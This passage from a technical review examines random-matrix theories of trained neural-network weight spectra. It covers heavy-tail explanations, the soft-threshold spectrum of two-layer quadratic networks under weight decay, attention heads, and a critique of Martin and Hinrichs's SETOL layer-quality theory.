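where π(F) is the density before training and Σ contains the overlaps between the labels. The exponential factor suppresses features that are weak in the directions the labels need. The determinant suppresses features that are larger than necessary. The constants are a = ρm/2 and b = ρs²/2, where m is the number of outputs, s² is the initial variance of the last layer's weights and ρ is the ratio of the two temperatures. Hodgkinson and colleagues call these constants α and β, so their β is not the repulsion exponent. It sets the scale of the spectrum.

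The formula allows three causes of a heavy tail:

- **Correlated data.** If the spectrum of Σ has a power-law tail, the features inherit the same exponent, provided that their own tail is lighter. This cannot be the whole explanation, because different architectures trained on the same data would then share an exponent, and measured exponents differ.
- **Low training temperature.** At high temperature the features keep their initial distribution. As the temperature falls, the determinant takes over, and it contributes a power of each eigenvalue instead of an exponential cutoff.
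- **Reduced eigenvector entropy.** If the architecture restricts the directions the eigenvectors can take, the eigenvalues repel one another less, and large ones become more common.

To capture the last cause, they replace the true joint density by one with repulsion exponent κ/n_e, where n_e is the number of eigenvalues, and choose κ to make the two densities as close as possible. In an ordinary matrix, κ equals n_e. They worked out κ for the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how strongly a weight change that affects one output on one example affects the others. It has one row for each combination of n examples and m outputs. For 1,000 examples and 10 outputs, the formulas give:

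| Structure of the kernel | Formula for κ | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal blocks that share eigenvectors | m/n − 1/(2n) | 0.01 |
| Separate symmetric blocks | (m − 1)mn/(mn − 1) | 9 |
| Eigenvectors factor into example and output parts | n/m + m/n | 100 |
| No structure | mn | 10,000 |

They derived the formulas for the diagonal, separate-block and unstructured cases, and obtained the other two by fitting formulas to numerical estimates.

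### The high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur family

When κ stays finite as the matrix grows, the histogram converges to the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur law, which has two shape parameters, κ and the ratio c. "Temperature" here refers to the gas of eigenvalues, whose random motion nearly overwhelms their repulsion, and not to the training temperature. As κ goes to infinity, this family of laws approaches the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) argues that the family should describe most stages of training, because it covers both random and heavy-tailed spectra without requiring heavy-tailed weights.

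If the average eigenvalue is 1, the joint density gives a variance of c(1 + 2/κ), compared with c for the Marchenko–Pastur law. In the batch-size experiment with the small AlexNet, the curves for the three smallest batches have κ = 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001. The first two have variances 1.4 and 2.1 times the Marchenko–Pastur value. At κ = 0.001, nearly all the eigenvalues are close to zero.

The tail depends on which matrix the family describes. For features, the density of large eigenvalues falls as a power with exponent 1 + κ(1 − c)/(2c), which is 1 + κ/2 for c = 0.5. The weights are related to the inverse of the feature matrix, and their tail has the form

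x^(κ(1+c)/(2c) − 1) e^(−κx/(2c))

Hodgkinson and colleagues call this a truncated power law, but the power decreases with x only if κ is below 2c/(1 + c), which is 0.49 for the small AlexNet's layer. The curves with κ = 5.5 and 1.9 are therefore broadened bulks with exponential tails and don't explain a genuine power law in the weights.

The theorem about weights also covers only the last layer, and it assumes that this layer exactly minimises the loss for the given features. The AlexNet layer is not the last one, since it has 1,000 outputs and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so applying the family to it is an extrapolation.

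The gaps between eigenvalues provide a sharper test. With a repulsion exponent of κ/n_e, neighbouring eigenvalues in a large matrix hardly repel, so about 9.5% of the gaps should be smaller than a tenth of the average gap, compared with 0.8% under Wigner's formula. Thamm and colleagues found that all 22 trained layers they tested were consistent with Wigner's formula. Reduced eigenvector entropy is therefore a poor explanation of the tail in those layers, although its curve might still match the histogram. Correlated data could still explain the tail, since they can change the histogram without changing the gap statistics.

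Hodgkinson and colleagues themselves say it is too early to link κ or the other parameters precisely to how well a network generalises.

### Prediction or fit

| Theory | Known before training | Measured during training or fitted afterwards | Sign that it does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson equation, Boltzmann machine | Target eigenvalues, η/B, relative widths | One constant for the widths | Spectrum changes when η and B are doubled together |
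| Dyson equation, transformer | Wigner's formula for the gaps | Area and variance of the bulk | Gaps don't follow Wigner's formula |
| *From SGD to Spectra*, largest singular values | Initial weights and learning rate | Gradients from the run | Forecast drifts away as a tail forms |
| *From SGD to Spectra*, tail | Shape of the matrix and learning rate | Diffusion constant and restoring force | Tail falls more slowly than an exponential |
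| High-temperature Marchenko–Pastur family | Ratio c | κ and the overall scale | Gaps do follow Wigner's formula |

Only the Boltzmann machine comes close to a full prediction. For the high-temperature family, a and b depend on the training setup in principle, but the temperature ratio ρ has no known value for a real optimiser. No rule gives κ for a particular hidden layer either, but because κ is the only shape parameter, setting it from the variance of the eigenvalues fixes the rest of the curve, including the tail, which can then be checked.

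### When the other layers train too

Park, Favoni and colleagues (2024), in *Random Matrix Theory for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, added a frozen second layer Z to the 2 × 2 model, so the network computes ZWx and only W is trained. Z makes the eigenvalues of WᵀW learn at different speeds and fluctuate by different amounts, even when their targets are equal. The resulting histogram had a higher peak and wider tails than the original theory allows. A formula with two separate widths fitted it well, and the gaps kept the same theoretical form.

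Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, studied a tanh network with three weight matrices. They trained only the middle one, a 16 × 32 matrix, and set the other two to the teacher's. With small initial weights and η/B well below 1, the eigenvalues converged to the teacher's. Noise dominated around η/B = 1, and at higher values the eigenvalues kept spreading. With large initial weights, the eigenvalues hardly moved because tanh was saturated. The theory locates the boundary of the noisy regime by comparing η/B, divided by the average initial gap between eigenvalues, with the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. That ratio has to be measured at the end of training, so the theory cannot predict the boundary in advance.

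When all the layers train, the potential for one matrix depends on the current values of the others. For example, if a network with two weights, u and w, outputs uwx and the correct product is 1, every pair with uw = 1 has zero loss. These pairs form a curve that extends to infinity, and the total Gibbs weight along it is infinite. Training with uniform noise therefore has no stationary distribution, and w can keep changing indefinitely while the network's predictions stay almost the same. A penalty on squared weights prevents this, but each layer's spectrum then depends on the penalty as well as the noise, and the layers have to be solved together.

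## The exact spectrum at the end of training in two-layer quadratic networks

A penalty on squared weights gives training a definite end point, and theorists can calculate the weight spectrum at that point for one kind of two-layer network. Its hidden units square their inputs and its readout weights stay fixed at one, so training changes only one weight matrix.

### From the weights to a single matrix

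The network has d inputs and p hidden units, with p at least as large as d. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√p) Σⱼ [(wⱼ·x)² − |wⱼ|²]/d

where the weight vectors wⱼ are the rows of the p × d matrix W. The subtracted term makes the output average to zero over Gaussian inputs. Multiplying out the squares gives

f(x) = Tr[S(xxᵀ − I)]/√d, with S = WᵀW/√(pd)

The output therefore depends on W only through S. The weight spectrum, meaning the eigenvalues of WᵀW/p, is the spectrum of S multiplied by √(d/p), so the two are equal when W is square. Rotating the hidden units among themselves changes W but not S or the singular values of W. The network's predictions thus determine the weight spectrum completely, unlike in a two-layer linear network with both layers trained.

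Training minimises the summed squared error on n examples plus weight decay, a constant λ_W times the sum of the squared weights. That sum equals √(pd) Tr S. With λ = λ_W√(p/d), the objective becomes

Σ_μ (y_μ − Tr[S(x_μx_μᵀ − I)]/√d)² + λd Tr S

over all symmetric matrices S without negative eigenvalues. For such matrices the trace is the sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm. As in a two-layer linear network with weight decay, this penalty favours matrices of low rank. Statisticians use it to recover a low-rank matrix from few measurements.

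The new objective is convex, although the original one is not. Because p is at least d, every allowed S corresponds to some W, and the original problem has no spurious local minima either. The final spectrum therefore doesn't depend on the initial weights or the optimiser if training converges.

Because S is factorised as S ∝ WᵀW and the penalty acts on W, the network starts to learn when n is of order d. A linear model that used the same quadratic features and penalised the squared entries of S would learn almost nothing until n was of order d².

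### The soft-threshold formula

Suppose a teacher of the same form, with matrix S\*, labels Gaussian inputs, and the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance Δ. The teacher's eigenvalues should not be negative, because the student could not reproduce them. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, find that the trained S has the spectrum of

(S\* + δZ − λεI)₊

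Here Z is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise whose entries have variance 1/d (2/d on the diagonal), and the plus sign means that negative eigenvalues are set to zero. The trained matrix is the teacher's matrix plus noise of strength δ, with the eigenvalues of the sum shifted down by λε and any that are then negative set to zero.

The formula is easiest to understand when data are plentiful. The summed squared error is then, up to a constant, 2n/d times the squared distance between S and a noisy copy of S\*. The noise comes from the labels and has strength δ = (d/2)√(Δ/n). With the penalty λd Tr S added, each eigenvalue L of S can be found separately by minimising (2n/d)(L − y)² + λdL over L ≥ 0, where y is the corresponding eigenvalue of the noisy copy. The minimum is at L = y − λd²/(4n), or at zero if that is negative, so ε = d²/(4n).

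With less data, both constants grow. Defilippis and colleagues give a pair of coupled equations for δ and ε. Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026), in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, add a formula for the training error, and the three together can be rearranged as

δ = (d/2)√(E_test/n), ε = (d²/4n)√(E_test/E_train)

where E_test and E_train are the mean squared errors on fresh and on training examples. The test error contains the label noise and also whatever the student has failed to learn, which acts as extra noise on the labels. The training error is smaller because the student has fitted some of the noise.

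Neither error is known before training, but the formula for S determines both. The excess error, half the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs, equals the sum of the squared entries of S − S\* divided by d. The ratio of the errors depends on the effective number m of free parameters that the fit uses: √(E_train/E_test) = 1 − m/n. One can start from a guess for δ and ε, compute the spectrum, update the two errors, and repeat until they stop changing. The inputs are n, d, Δ, λ and the teacher's spectrum, and no parameters are fitted to the trained weights.

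The derivation replaces each input matrix (xxᵀ − I)/√d with a symmetric Gaussian matrix of the same variance, which leaves the result unchanged in the large-size limit. The problem then becomes linear regression with the matrix S as the unknown, which can be solved with an iterative algorithm called approximate message passing. Each round forms a new estimate of S from the current errors, then subtracts a constant from its eigenvalues and sets any negative ones to zero. In a large system, the estimate before the subtraction looks like the teacher plus Gaussian noise, and a few equations, called state evolution, track the strength of that noise from round to round. The algorithm converges to the minimum of the training objective, so its final round describes the trained weights.

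### A worked example

Take d = 800 inputs, n = 160,000 examples and label noise of variance close to 1. Then d²/(4n) is 1, and δ and ε are both close to 1. The noise matrix alone has a semicircular spectrum from −2δ to 2δ. A teacher eigenvalue s emerges from this bulk only if it exceeds δ, which is the BBP transition for symmetric matrices. It then appears at s + δ²/s, and its eigenvector has a squared overlap of 1 − δ²/s² with the teacher's. Suppose that the teacher has three nonzero eigenvalues, 3, 1.2 and 0.8, and set δ = 1:

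| Teacher eigenvalue | In S\* + δZ | After training, λε = 1.5 | After training, λε = 2.2 | Squared overlap in S\* + δZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | 1.83 | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | hidden in the bulk | hidden | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (797 times) | bulk from −2 to 2 | about 7% survive, below 0.5 | 0 | – |

At λε = 1.5 the trained matrix has about 60 positive eigenvalues, but only two of them come from the teacher, and the second is barely above the edge of the noise. At λε = 2.2 only one positive eigenvalue is left.

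The surviving bulk is the right-hand end of a semicircle. Its density is highest just above zero and falls to zero at 2δ − λε. The remaining eigenvalues are exactly zero. In contrast, the density of a Marchenko–Pastur bulk diverges at zero if W is square and has a gap above zero if W is not.

The formula can also be inverted to recover the teacher's eigenvalue s from an observed outlier x. Given δ and λε, one solves s + δ²/s = x + λε, which corrects for both the noise and the weight decay.

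The approximate squared error of each part of the trained matrix shows what weight decay costs and gains. Dividing the total by 800 gives the excess error:

| λε | Direction with s = 3 | Direction with s = 1.2 | Direction with s = 0.8 | Noise bulk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.58 | 1.33 | 0.64 | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 1.42 | 0.64 | 0 | 5.7 |
| 2.2 | 4.24 | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0 | 6.3 |

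A network that always outputs zero would score 11.1. The best of these three settings is the one where the noise bulk just disappears, which generally happens near λ = 4√(Δn)/d, or 2 here. More decay only distorts the directions that the student has learned. Keeping a visible outlier can also reduce the error very little. At λε = 1.5, keeping the direction with s = 1.2 lowers its error only from 1.44 to 1.33, because its eigenvector is mostly noise.

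The better value of λε depends on d. If d were 100 and δ still 1, the bulk would contain only about seven eigenvalues and contribute 0.4, so λε = 1.5 would be better than λε = 2.

### The phases of a power-law teacher

Defilippis and colleagues then study a teacher whose i-th eigenvalue is √d i^(−γ), with γ above 1/2 so that the sum of squares stays finite. The trained spectrum takes several forms depending on n and λ, most of which they name after Martin and Mahoney's phases. In the table, weak decay means that λ is far below 4√(Δn)/d, so some of the noise bulk remains, and strong decay means that λ is far above that value.

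| Weight decay | Number of examples | Trained spectrum | Scale of the excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | far below d | Rank collapse: mostly zeros and a sliver of noise | same as predicting zero |
| Weak | d to d^((18γ−5)/(14γ−5)) | Outliers and a small bulk | (d/n)^(1−1/(2γ)) |
| Weak | from there to d² | More outliers, but a heavier bulk | (n/d²)^(2/5) |
| Weak | d²/4 | A huge bulk | λ^(−2/3) |
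| Weak | d² to d^(2γ+1) | Outliers that merge into a shrinking bulk | d²/n |
| Weak | above d^(2γ+1) | Heavy tail | d²/n |
| Strong | below about λd^(3/2)/4 | Rank collapse: all zeros | same as predicting zero |
| Strong | λd^(3/2) to λd^(3/2+γ) | Outliers and zeros | (λd^(3/2)/n)^(2−1/γ) |
| Strong | above λd^(3/2+γ) | Heavy tail, shifted down | (λd²/n)² |

Three sources of error explain the last column. The student can learn noise, which appears as the bulk. It can miss teacher directions, which stay hidden in the bulk or fall below the cutoff. It can also learn a direction inaccurately, because the eigenvector is noisy or the eigenvalue is shifted downward.

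Under weak decay, the number of outliers grows with n as about (4n/(Δd))^(1/(2γ)) until all the teacher's directions are visible. The error falls with n only at first, while the missing directions dominate it. As n approaches d², each noise eigenvalue gets slightly smaller, but their number grows as n^(3/5), so the total noise in the weights increases. With d = 800 and n = 19,400, roughly 90 noise eigenvalues survive.

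The error peaks at n = d²/4. A symmetric d × d matrix has about d²/2 free entries, but when noise dominates, the cutoff removes the half of the eigenvalues that would be negative. That leaves about d²/4 free parameters, just enough to fit every training label, including its noise. The worked example has exactly d²/4 training examples. Lowering λ from 2 to 0.01 would raise its excess error from 0.007 to about 4.6, more than 300 times the error of predicting zero. The noise strength δ would rise to about 3.2, above the teacher's largest eigenvalue of 3, so the bulk would hide all three teacher directions.

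Beyond the peak, the bulk shrinks and the remaining teacher directions emerge from it one after another. The last ones emerge only when n exceeds d^(2γ+1). For γ = 1 and d = 800, that is about 500 million examples, or 800 for each weight of a square W. Strong weight decay doesn't reduce this requirement, because the shift must then be smaller than the teacher's smallest eigenvalue. A partial tail appears with far fewer examples. With Δ = 0.5 and four examples per weight, about 155 of the 800 eigenvalues lie above the bulk.

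With the right amount of weight decay, the error never rises as n grows. Defilippis and colleagues show that it shrinks at the same rate as the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest average error any method can reach. When the bulk would otherwise increase the error, the best λ scales as √n/d, up to logarithmic factors. When it would not, any smaller λ gives the same rate.

Without label noise, the spectrum has fewer phases. About n/d outliers appear, since n examples can determine at most n/d directions with d components each. When n is much larger than d² and there is no weight decay, the trained spectrum equals the teacher's.

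Much the same table holds for a simpler model, the diagonal network, which multiplies each input by two trained weights and adds up the results. Weight decay becomes a penalty on the absolute size of each product, so each trained product is a noisy copy of the teacher's, moved towards zero and cut off at zero. Apart from the term for learned noise, the error rates match those of the quadratic network if n replaces n/d. This suggests that the phases come from the threshold rather than from squaring the inputs. But the noise in a diagonal network is made of independent numbers, which don't repel one another, so its bulk has no sharp edge.

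### Why the heavy tail copies the teacher

The number of teacher eigenvalues above x is (√d/x)^(1/γ), so their density falls as x^(−1−1/γ), giving a tail exponent of α = 1 + 1/γ. Once the student has recovered all the directions, the spectrum of its weights has the same exponent. The tail comes from the teacher rather than from training, so a student trained perfectly on a teacher with three nonzero eigenvalues would have three outliers and no tail.

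Defilippis and colleagues see their result as a first-principles explanation of the observed link between heavy tails and generalisation. For a fixed power-law teacher, the spectrum does change from a few outliers to a heavy tail as more data arrive, and the error falls. Across different tasks, however, networks with smaller exponents α would generalise better only because their teachers are easier to learn. The best possible error falls as (d/n)^((3−α)/2) until n reaches d^(2γ+1), so increasing n a hundredfold divides the error by about 32 if α = 1.5, by 10 if α = 2, and by only 3 if α = 2.5.

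The exponent is much less useful for comparing two networks trained on the same task, since both inherit it from the same teacher. Too much weight decay can also make the tail look heavier while the error grows. After a shift of λε, a density x^(−α) becomes (x + λε)^(−α), whose local exponent at x is αx/(x + λε). For α = 2, this is 1 at x = λε and 1.6 at x = 4λε. A power-law fit that starts at too small an x would therefore give an α well below 2 just because the network is over-regularised.

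The model also has no special behavior at α = 2, the value that Martin and Hinrichs treat as the mark of an ideal layer, and the error rate changes smoothly through it. Since γ is above 1/2, α always lies between 1 and 3. Seven of the eight exponents that Thamm and colleagues measured fall in the upper half of this range, but the theory cannot produce the larger values, up to 6, that are common in well-trained networks.

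### Proofs, conjectures and simulations

The results have different levels of support:

| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| Reduction to a convex problem in S, for p at least d | Proved |
| Spectrum and error when n/d² and λ stay fixed as d grows, and the teacher's spectrum has a limit | Proved for p at least d |
| The same equations for power-law teachers and other growth rates of n and λ | Conjectured, supported by simulations |
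| Error rates in the phase table | Derived from the conjecture with a further approximation |

*The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proves the proportional case using the convexity of the problem. Antoine Maillard and colleagues (2024) had earlier calculated the Bayes-optimal error for learning a quadratic teacher, with width proportional to d, from on the order of d² examples.

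Defilippis and colleagues make a further approximation for the power-law teacher. They first assume that only a small fraction of its eigenvalues are nonzero, so that the bulk stays a semicircle, and then extend the results to all d eigenvalues. This is safest when there are few outliers. In the heavy-tail phases, where every eigenvalue comes from the teacher, the rates are more reliable than their prefactors.

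To test the predicted spectra, they trained networks with 800 inputs, or 400 for the heavy tail under strong decay. The runs with weak decay (λ = 1/d) used 100, 19,400 and 1.28 million examples, and those with strong decay (λ = √d) used between 800 examples and 20 million. The histograms of trained eigenvalues followed the predicted bulk and outliers in all six cases. The predicted error also matched simulations with 100 to 800 inputs, far outside the range the proof covers.

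The inputs are Gaussian, and the teacher has exactly the same form as the student. The simulations used LBFGS, a full-batch optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss, and ran it until convergence. They therefore confirm the formula for the minimum, but not for a typical SGD run that stops early. The two can differ a lot when λ is very small. If n is below d²/4, many matrices fit the training data perfectly, and weight decay takes a long time to select the one with the smallest trace.

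Anyone with a trained quadratic network can check the formula without knowing the teacher. The training and test errors determine δ and ε, and the bulk of S should end at 2δ − λε. If it ends elsewhere, the theory does not fit that network. Two other signs of a poor fit are a spectrum that changes with the initial weights and, under weak decay, a lack of zero eigenvalues when n is well below d².

Simon Martin, Giulio Biroli and Francis Bach (2026) analysed training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from random initial weights and with n of order d². According to Girardin and colleagues, the equations Martin and colleagues derived for the state after a long time match those for the minimum. The gradient-flow analysis also covers networks with fewer hidden units than inputs, whose training problem is not convex.

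### Fewer hidden units than inputs

If p is smaller than d, the matrix S has at most p nonzero eigenvalues. Girardin and colleagues find that the formula still holds, except that only the p largest eigenvalues remain after the shift and the cutoff at zero. The equations for δ and ε keep the same form, but their solution now depends on the width. When W is transposed to measure its spectrum, there are p eigenvalues, equal to the p largest eigenvalues of S multiplied by √(p/d).

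For weak decay and n between d and d², the error depends on the width in four stages:

1. While p is below the number of teacher directions that the data can reveal, all p eigenvalues are outliers that align with the teacher. The error comes from the directions left out and falls as p^(1−2γ).
2. Once the visible teacher directions run out, each further hidden unit adds a noise eigenvalue. The error rises as Δpd/n.
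3. When the number of weights pd reaches about n, the network can fit the training labels exactly. Extra width then spreads the noise over more but smaller eigenvalues, and the error falls as Δn/(4pd).
4. Above a width of order n^(3/5)d^(−1/5), the unrestricted solution already has rank below p, and further width changes nothing.

Near the lower end of this range of n, the missing teacher directions can hide the rise and fall in the middle stages.

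The best width is usually of order (n/d)^(1/(2γ)), at the end of the first stage. With d = 400, γ = 1.25, Δ = 0.5 and n = 40,000, the earlier formula for the number of outliers gives about 14. A network this narrow learns the strongest teacher directions and has too few neurons to fit the noise as well, so its spectrum contains outliers and no bulk. Its error scales like that of a wide network with optimal weight decay. Training a wide network with weak decay and then keeping only the largest eigenvalues also achieves this rate, and the training problem stays convex.

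The theory for narrow networks has weaker foundations. It relies on a replica calculation that assumes replica symmetry, the simplest option, which amounts to assuming that approximate message passing finds the global minimum even though the problem is not convex. A standard stability check supports this assumption when the rank limit falls between outliers. When the limit falls inside the noise bulk, as in the second and third stages, the check fails unless n is far above d² log d. Simulations with 400 inputs nevertheless matched the predicted errors closely, even for a single hidden unit, and Girardin and colleagues doubt that the check is meaningful outside the strict large-size limit.

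### The query and key weights of one attention head

An attention head with query matrix Q and key matrix K scores tokens x and x′ by xᵀQKᵀx′. The score depends on Q and K only through their product A = QKᵀ, much as a quadratic network depends on its weights only through S. As in a two-layer linear network, weight decay on Q and K acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on A and gives both matrices the same singular values, which are the square roots of those of A.

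Fabrizio Boncoraglio and colleagues (2026) built a theory of the error and weight spectra of a single attention head on this kind of model. Girardin and colleagues report that the head's learning curves follow the same scaling laws as the quadratic network if the query and key matrices have width at least d. Heads in language models such as OLMo 2 are much narrower, and Girardin and colleagues expect their results for narrow networks to carry over to these heads.

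The narrow peaks that Borodin and colleagues measured in the spectra of OLMo 2 heads are also hard to explain with the soft-threshold formula. Adding Gaussian noise smooths a spectrum, so the formula yields narrow peaks only if the teacher's own spectrum has them, and nobody knows the teacher for natural language.

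## Theories that take a layer's spectrum as input

Two theories don't need a known teacher because they take the measured spectrum of a trained layer as input. From it, they compute a score that should track the network's performance on new data. Neither can predict a spectrum, but both are meant to explain why heavy-tailed spectra are associated with good models.

In *SETOL*, Charles Martin and Christopher Hinrichs borrow the approach from quantum chemistry. In the 1950s, theoretical chemists described the electrons of certain carbon molecules with a simplified model, fitted its parameters to measured molecules, and then applied it to other molecules. The model worked well for years before theorists, including Martin, showed how to calculate its parameters from first principles. In SETOL, the eigenvalues of a trained layer take the place of the fitted parameters.

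### The trained layer as teacher

Martin and Hinrichs use the trained network itself as the teacher, whereas in the usual teacher–student setting the theorist invents one. Suppose someone retrains the same architecture many times, with slightly different starting weights and settings, and each new network learns to copy the first one's outputs. If the copies agree closely with the original, the training procedure reliably produces similar networks and the original is typical. This agreement measures precision, which equals accuracy only if the original network labels its examples correctly, since copies that all repeat the same mistake also agree.

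The calculation starts from a linear perceptron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. If the student and teacher vectors have unit length, the student's average error is 1 − R, where R is their overlap. In the Gibbs distribution, each student gets a statistical weight of exp(−nβ(1 − R)), where n is the number of examples and β = 1/T. Students with a large overlap fit better, but there are far fewer of them. For a vector of m weights the balance between the two lies at

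R/(1 − R²) = nβ/m

so the typical overlap is 0.10 when nβ/m is 0.1, 0.62 when it is 1, and 0.95 when it is 10. More data or less noise pulls the students towards the teacher.

Two approximations make this calculation simple enough to extend to matrices. The annealed approximation averages Z over random training sets and then takes the logarithm, instead of averaging the logarithm as the replica method does. The high-temperature approximation keeps only the first power of β in the average over the data. Together they make the average training error equal to the average test error, so the theory cannot describe overfitting. Martin and Hinrichs instead diagnose overfitting when a layer violates the theory's assumptions.

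### From an overlap to a layer quality

For a whole layer, the vectors become N × M matrices S and T, and the overlap becomes the M × M matrix R = SᵀT/N. T is the measured weight matrix. Martin and Hinrichs work with the squared overlap because they can evaluate its average:

Q² = ⟨Tr RᵀR⟩ = ⟨Tr TᵀAT⟩/N, with A = SSᵀ/N

The brackets average over students, and Q is the layer quality. The theory assumes that the students' spectra have the same form and tail exponent as the teacher's. This leaves only an average over the ways the students' singular vectors can point relative to the teacher's.

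Physicists call this kind of average an HCIZ integral, after Harish-Chandra, Itzykson and Zuber. It averages exp(Tr[AOBOᵀ]) over all rotations O, where A and B are fixed symmetric matrices. When B has low rank and the matrices are very large, a result by Tanaka expresses the integral through the R-transform of A's spectrum. The R-transform takes three steps to compute:

1. Average 1/(z − λ) over the eigenvalues λ to get a function G(z).
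2. Find the inverse function B(z), which satisfies B(G(z)) = z.
3. Subtract: R(z) = B(z) − 1/z.

The R-transform expands in powers of z as R(z) = κ₁ + κ₂z + κ₃z² + …, where κ₁ is the mean of the eigenvalues and κ₂ is their variance. For the Marchenko–Pastur law with σ = 1, R(z) = 1/(1 − cz). The R-transform of the sum of two large, independent, randomly oriented matrices is the sum of their R-transforms, much as the variances of independent random numbers add.

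Tanaka's result turns the quality into a sum over the teacher's largest eigenvalues, from a cutoff λ_min upwards:

Q² = Σᵢ g(λᵢ), where g(λ) is the integral of R(z) from λ_min to λ

This formula does not depend on the amount of data or the temperature, although both matter a great deal in the perceptron, as the three overlaps above show. They cancel only if the logarithm of an average of exp(tX) is proportional to t, which requires X to be constant. Here X is the overlap, and for a spectrum with finite variance it is the same for every orientation only if all the student's eigenvalues are equal. The cancellation of nβ is therefore doubtful for the spectra the theory addresses, and it is safer to read Q as a score based on the shape of the spectrum than as an estimate of accuracy.

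### Two conditions for an ideal layer

Switching from an average over S to one over A introduces a factor of roughly det(A)^(N/2), which counts the students that share the same A. Martin and Hinrichs assume that this factor varies independently of the overlap, which they describe as a mathematical convenience. They then require the factor to equal 1, so the product of the retained eigenvalues must be 1 and the sum of their logarithms must be zero.

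This is called the exact renormalization group condition, after a physics method that replaces a system with a smaller one that behaves the same way at large scales. Here the smaller system is the set of directions with the largest eigenvalues, which, according to the theory, contains everything that helps the network generalise.

To apply the condition, one sorts the eigenvalues and adds their logarithms from the largest down. The sum grows while the eigenvalues exceed 1 and then shrinks, and λ_min is the point where it returns to zero. A suitable cutoff exists for most spectra, so finding one proves little. The informative test is whether it falls at the place where a separate fit says the power law begins. For an ideal layer, Martin and Hinrichs conjecture that

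- the tail follows a power law with α = 2, and
- the logarithms of the eigenvalues in that same tail add up to zero.

They report that the two conditions hold at the same time in small experiments and in many layers of VGG, ResNet, Llama and Falcon models. This is their best evidence, because the second condition does not come from fitting α. However, the second condition depends on how one normalises the weight matrix first, since doubling the matrix quadruples every eigenvalue and moves the cutoff.

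The second condition can hold at values of α other than 2. For a pure power law that starts at λ₀, the average logarithm is ln λ₀ + 1/(α − 1), so the logarithms sum to zero if the tail starts at 0.37 for α = 2, at 0.61 for α = 3, or at 0.72 for α = 4. Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge that their theory does not require the best model to have α = 2. That value comes from the measurements on which heavy-tailed self-regularization is based.

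They also explain it by saying that the variance of a power law becomes infinite below 2, but for a density λ^(−α) the variance is already infinite at α = 3, and the mean diverges at α = 2. The mean eigenvalue is the mean squared weight, so their related statement that such layers have an anomalously large weight variance is more accurate. In a finite layer, lowering α concentrates the total in the largest eigenvalues. In a tail of 1,000 eigenvalues, the largest typically holds about 2% of the total when α = 3, a seventh when α = 2 and half when α = 1.5, so a layer with α far below 2 depends mostly on a few directions.

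Hadfield uses a new measure of the effective number of dimensions in a cloud of points, applies it to weight matrices with power-law spectra, and finds the same critical exponents. This agreement is weak evidence about learning, because the measure matches moments of a distribution, and any such measure probably changes its behaviour at the exponents where a moment diverges.

### From the quality to the exponent

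To get a number out of the formula, one has to choose an R-transform for the tail. Martin and Hinrichs try several:

| Model of the tail | R(z) | Approximate Q² |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outliers | a constant, the sum of the retained eigenvalues | (Σλᵢ)² |
| Free Cauchy, for α = 2 | a + iγ | aλ_max |
| Lévy–Wigner, for α below 2 | a constant times z^(α−2) | λ_max^(α−1) |
| Inverse Marchenko–Pastur | [κ − √(κ(κ − 2z))]/z | κ Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min) |

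Here a, γ and κ are adjustable parameters, and this κ is unrelated to the one in the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur family.

The free Cauchy model is meant to explain why a small α goes with high quality. In this model, quality grows with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, which is usually larger when the tail is heavier. To get from λ_max to α, Martin and Hinrichs assume, only for illustration, that log λ_max is proportional to 1/α. The Lévy–Wigner and inverse Marchenko–Pastur models lead to a second metric, α log λ_max, which Martin had used in earlier comparisons of pretrained models.

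Some of these steps fail. The first model adds the R-transforms of single eigenvalues, but R-transforms add only for sums of independent matrices, not for the eigenvalues within one matrix. The second metric has the wrong sign, because the theory gives a quality that increases with α log λ_max, whereas an earlier study found that α log λ_max fell as models improved. Martin and Hinrichs think a different normalisation made the logarithm negative in the earlier work, but they have not checked this rigorously.

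Under the inverse Marchenko–Pastur model, the formula also has no optimum at α = 2. Martin and Hinrichs set α = 2κ from simulated spectra, although one of their examples with κ = 0.5 has a fitted α of 1.86, where the rule gives 1. With that rule and a pure power-law tail, Q² per retained eigenvalue is α/(2(α − 1)). This is 0.67 at α = 4, 1 at α = 2 and 1.5 at α = 1.5, so the quality keeps rising as α falls past 2, where the layer is supposed to start overfitting.

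### Several layers at once

The theories so far treat a single weight matrix. In a linear network with three weight matrices, the overlap between student and teacher contains the product of all six of their weight matrices. Martin and Hinrichs consider three ways to handle this product.

Martin and Hinrichs expand the average into a term for each layer plus cross terms between layers. They do not know how to write the cross terms, because the matrices are not all square and of the same size, so they assume that the layers are statistically independent and drop these terms. The quality of the model is then the product of the layer qualities, and its logarithm, averaged over layers, is the model's score. They could instead multiply each network's matrices into one and apply the theory to the result, but that would give no information about individual layers.

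As a correction, they propose adding the correlations between layers empirically. Their WeightWatcher software can measure these correlations, but the theory does not include them.

The missing cross term matters because layers have to fit together. Permuting the columns of the second layer's weight matrix in any trained network leaves every singular value unchanged, and therefore also α, the sum of logarithms and every layer quality. Yet the network would do little better than guess, because the second layer would receive the first layer's outputs in the wrong order. A useful cross term would have to measure whether the output directions that one layer amplifies match the input directions that the next layer amplifies, which depends on the singular vectors.

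### Freezing layers in a small network

Martin and Hinrichs tested the theory on a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. The first weight matrix has about 230,000 weights, 88% of the total, and the second has 30,000. They trained every configuration from five random starts and stopped when the training loss had improved by no more than 0.0001 over three epochs.

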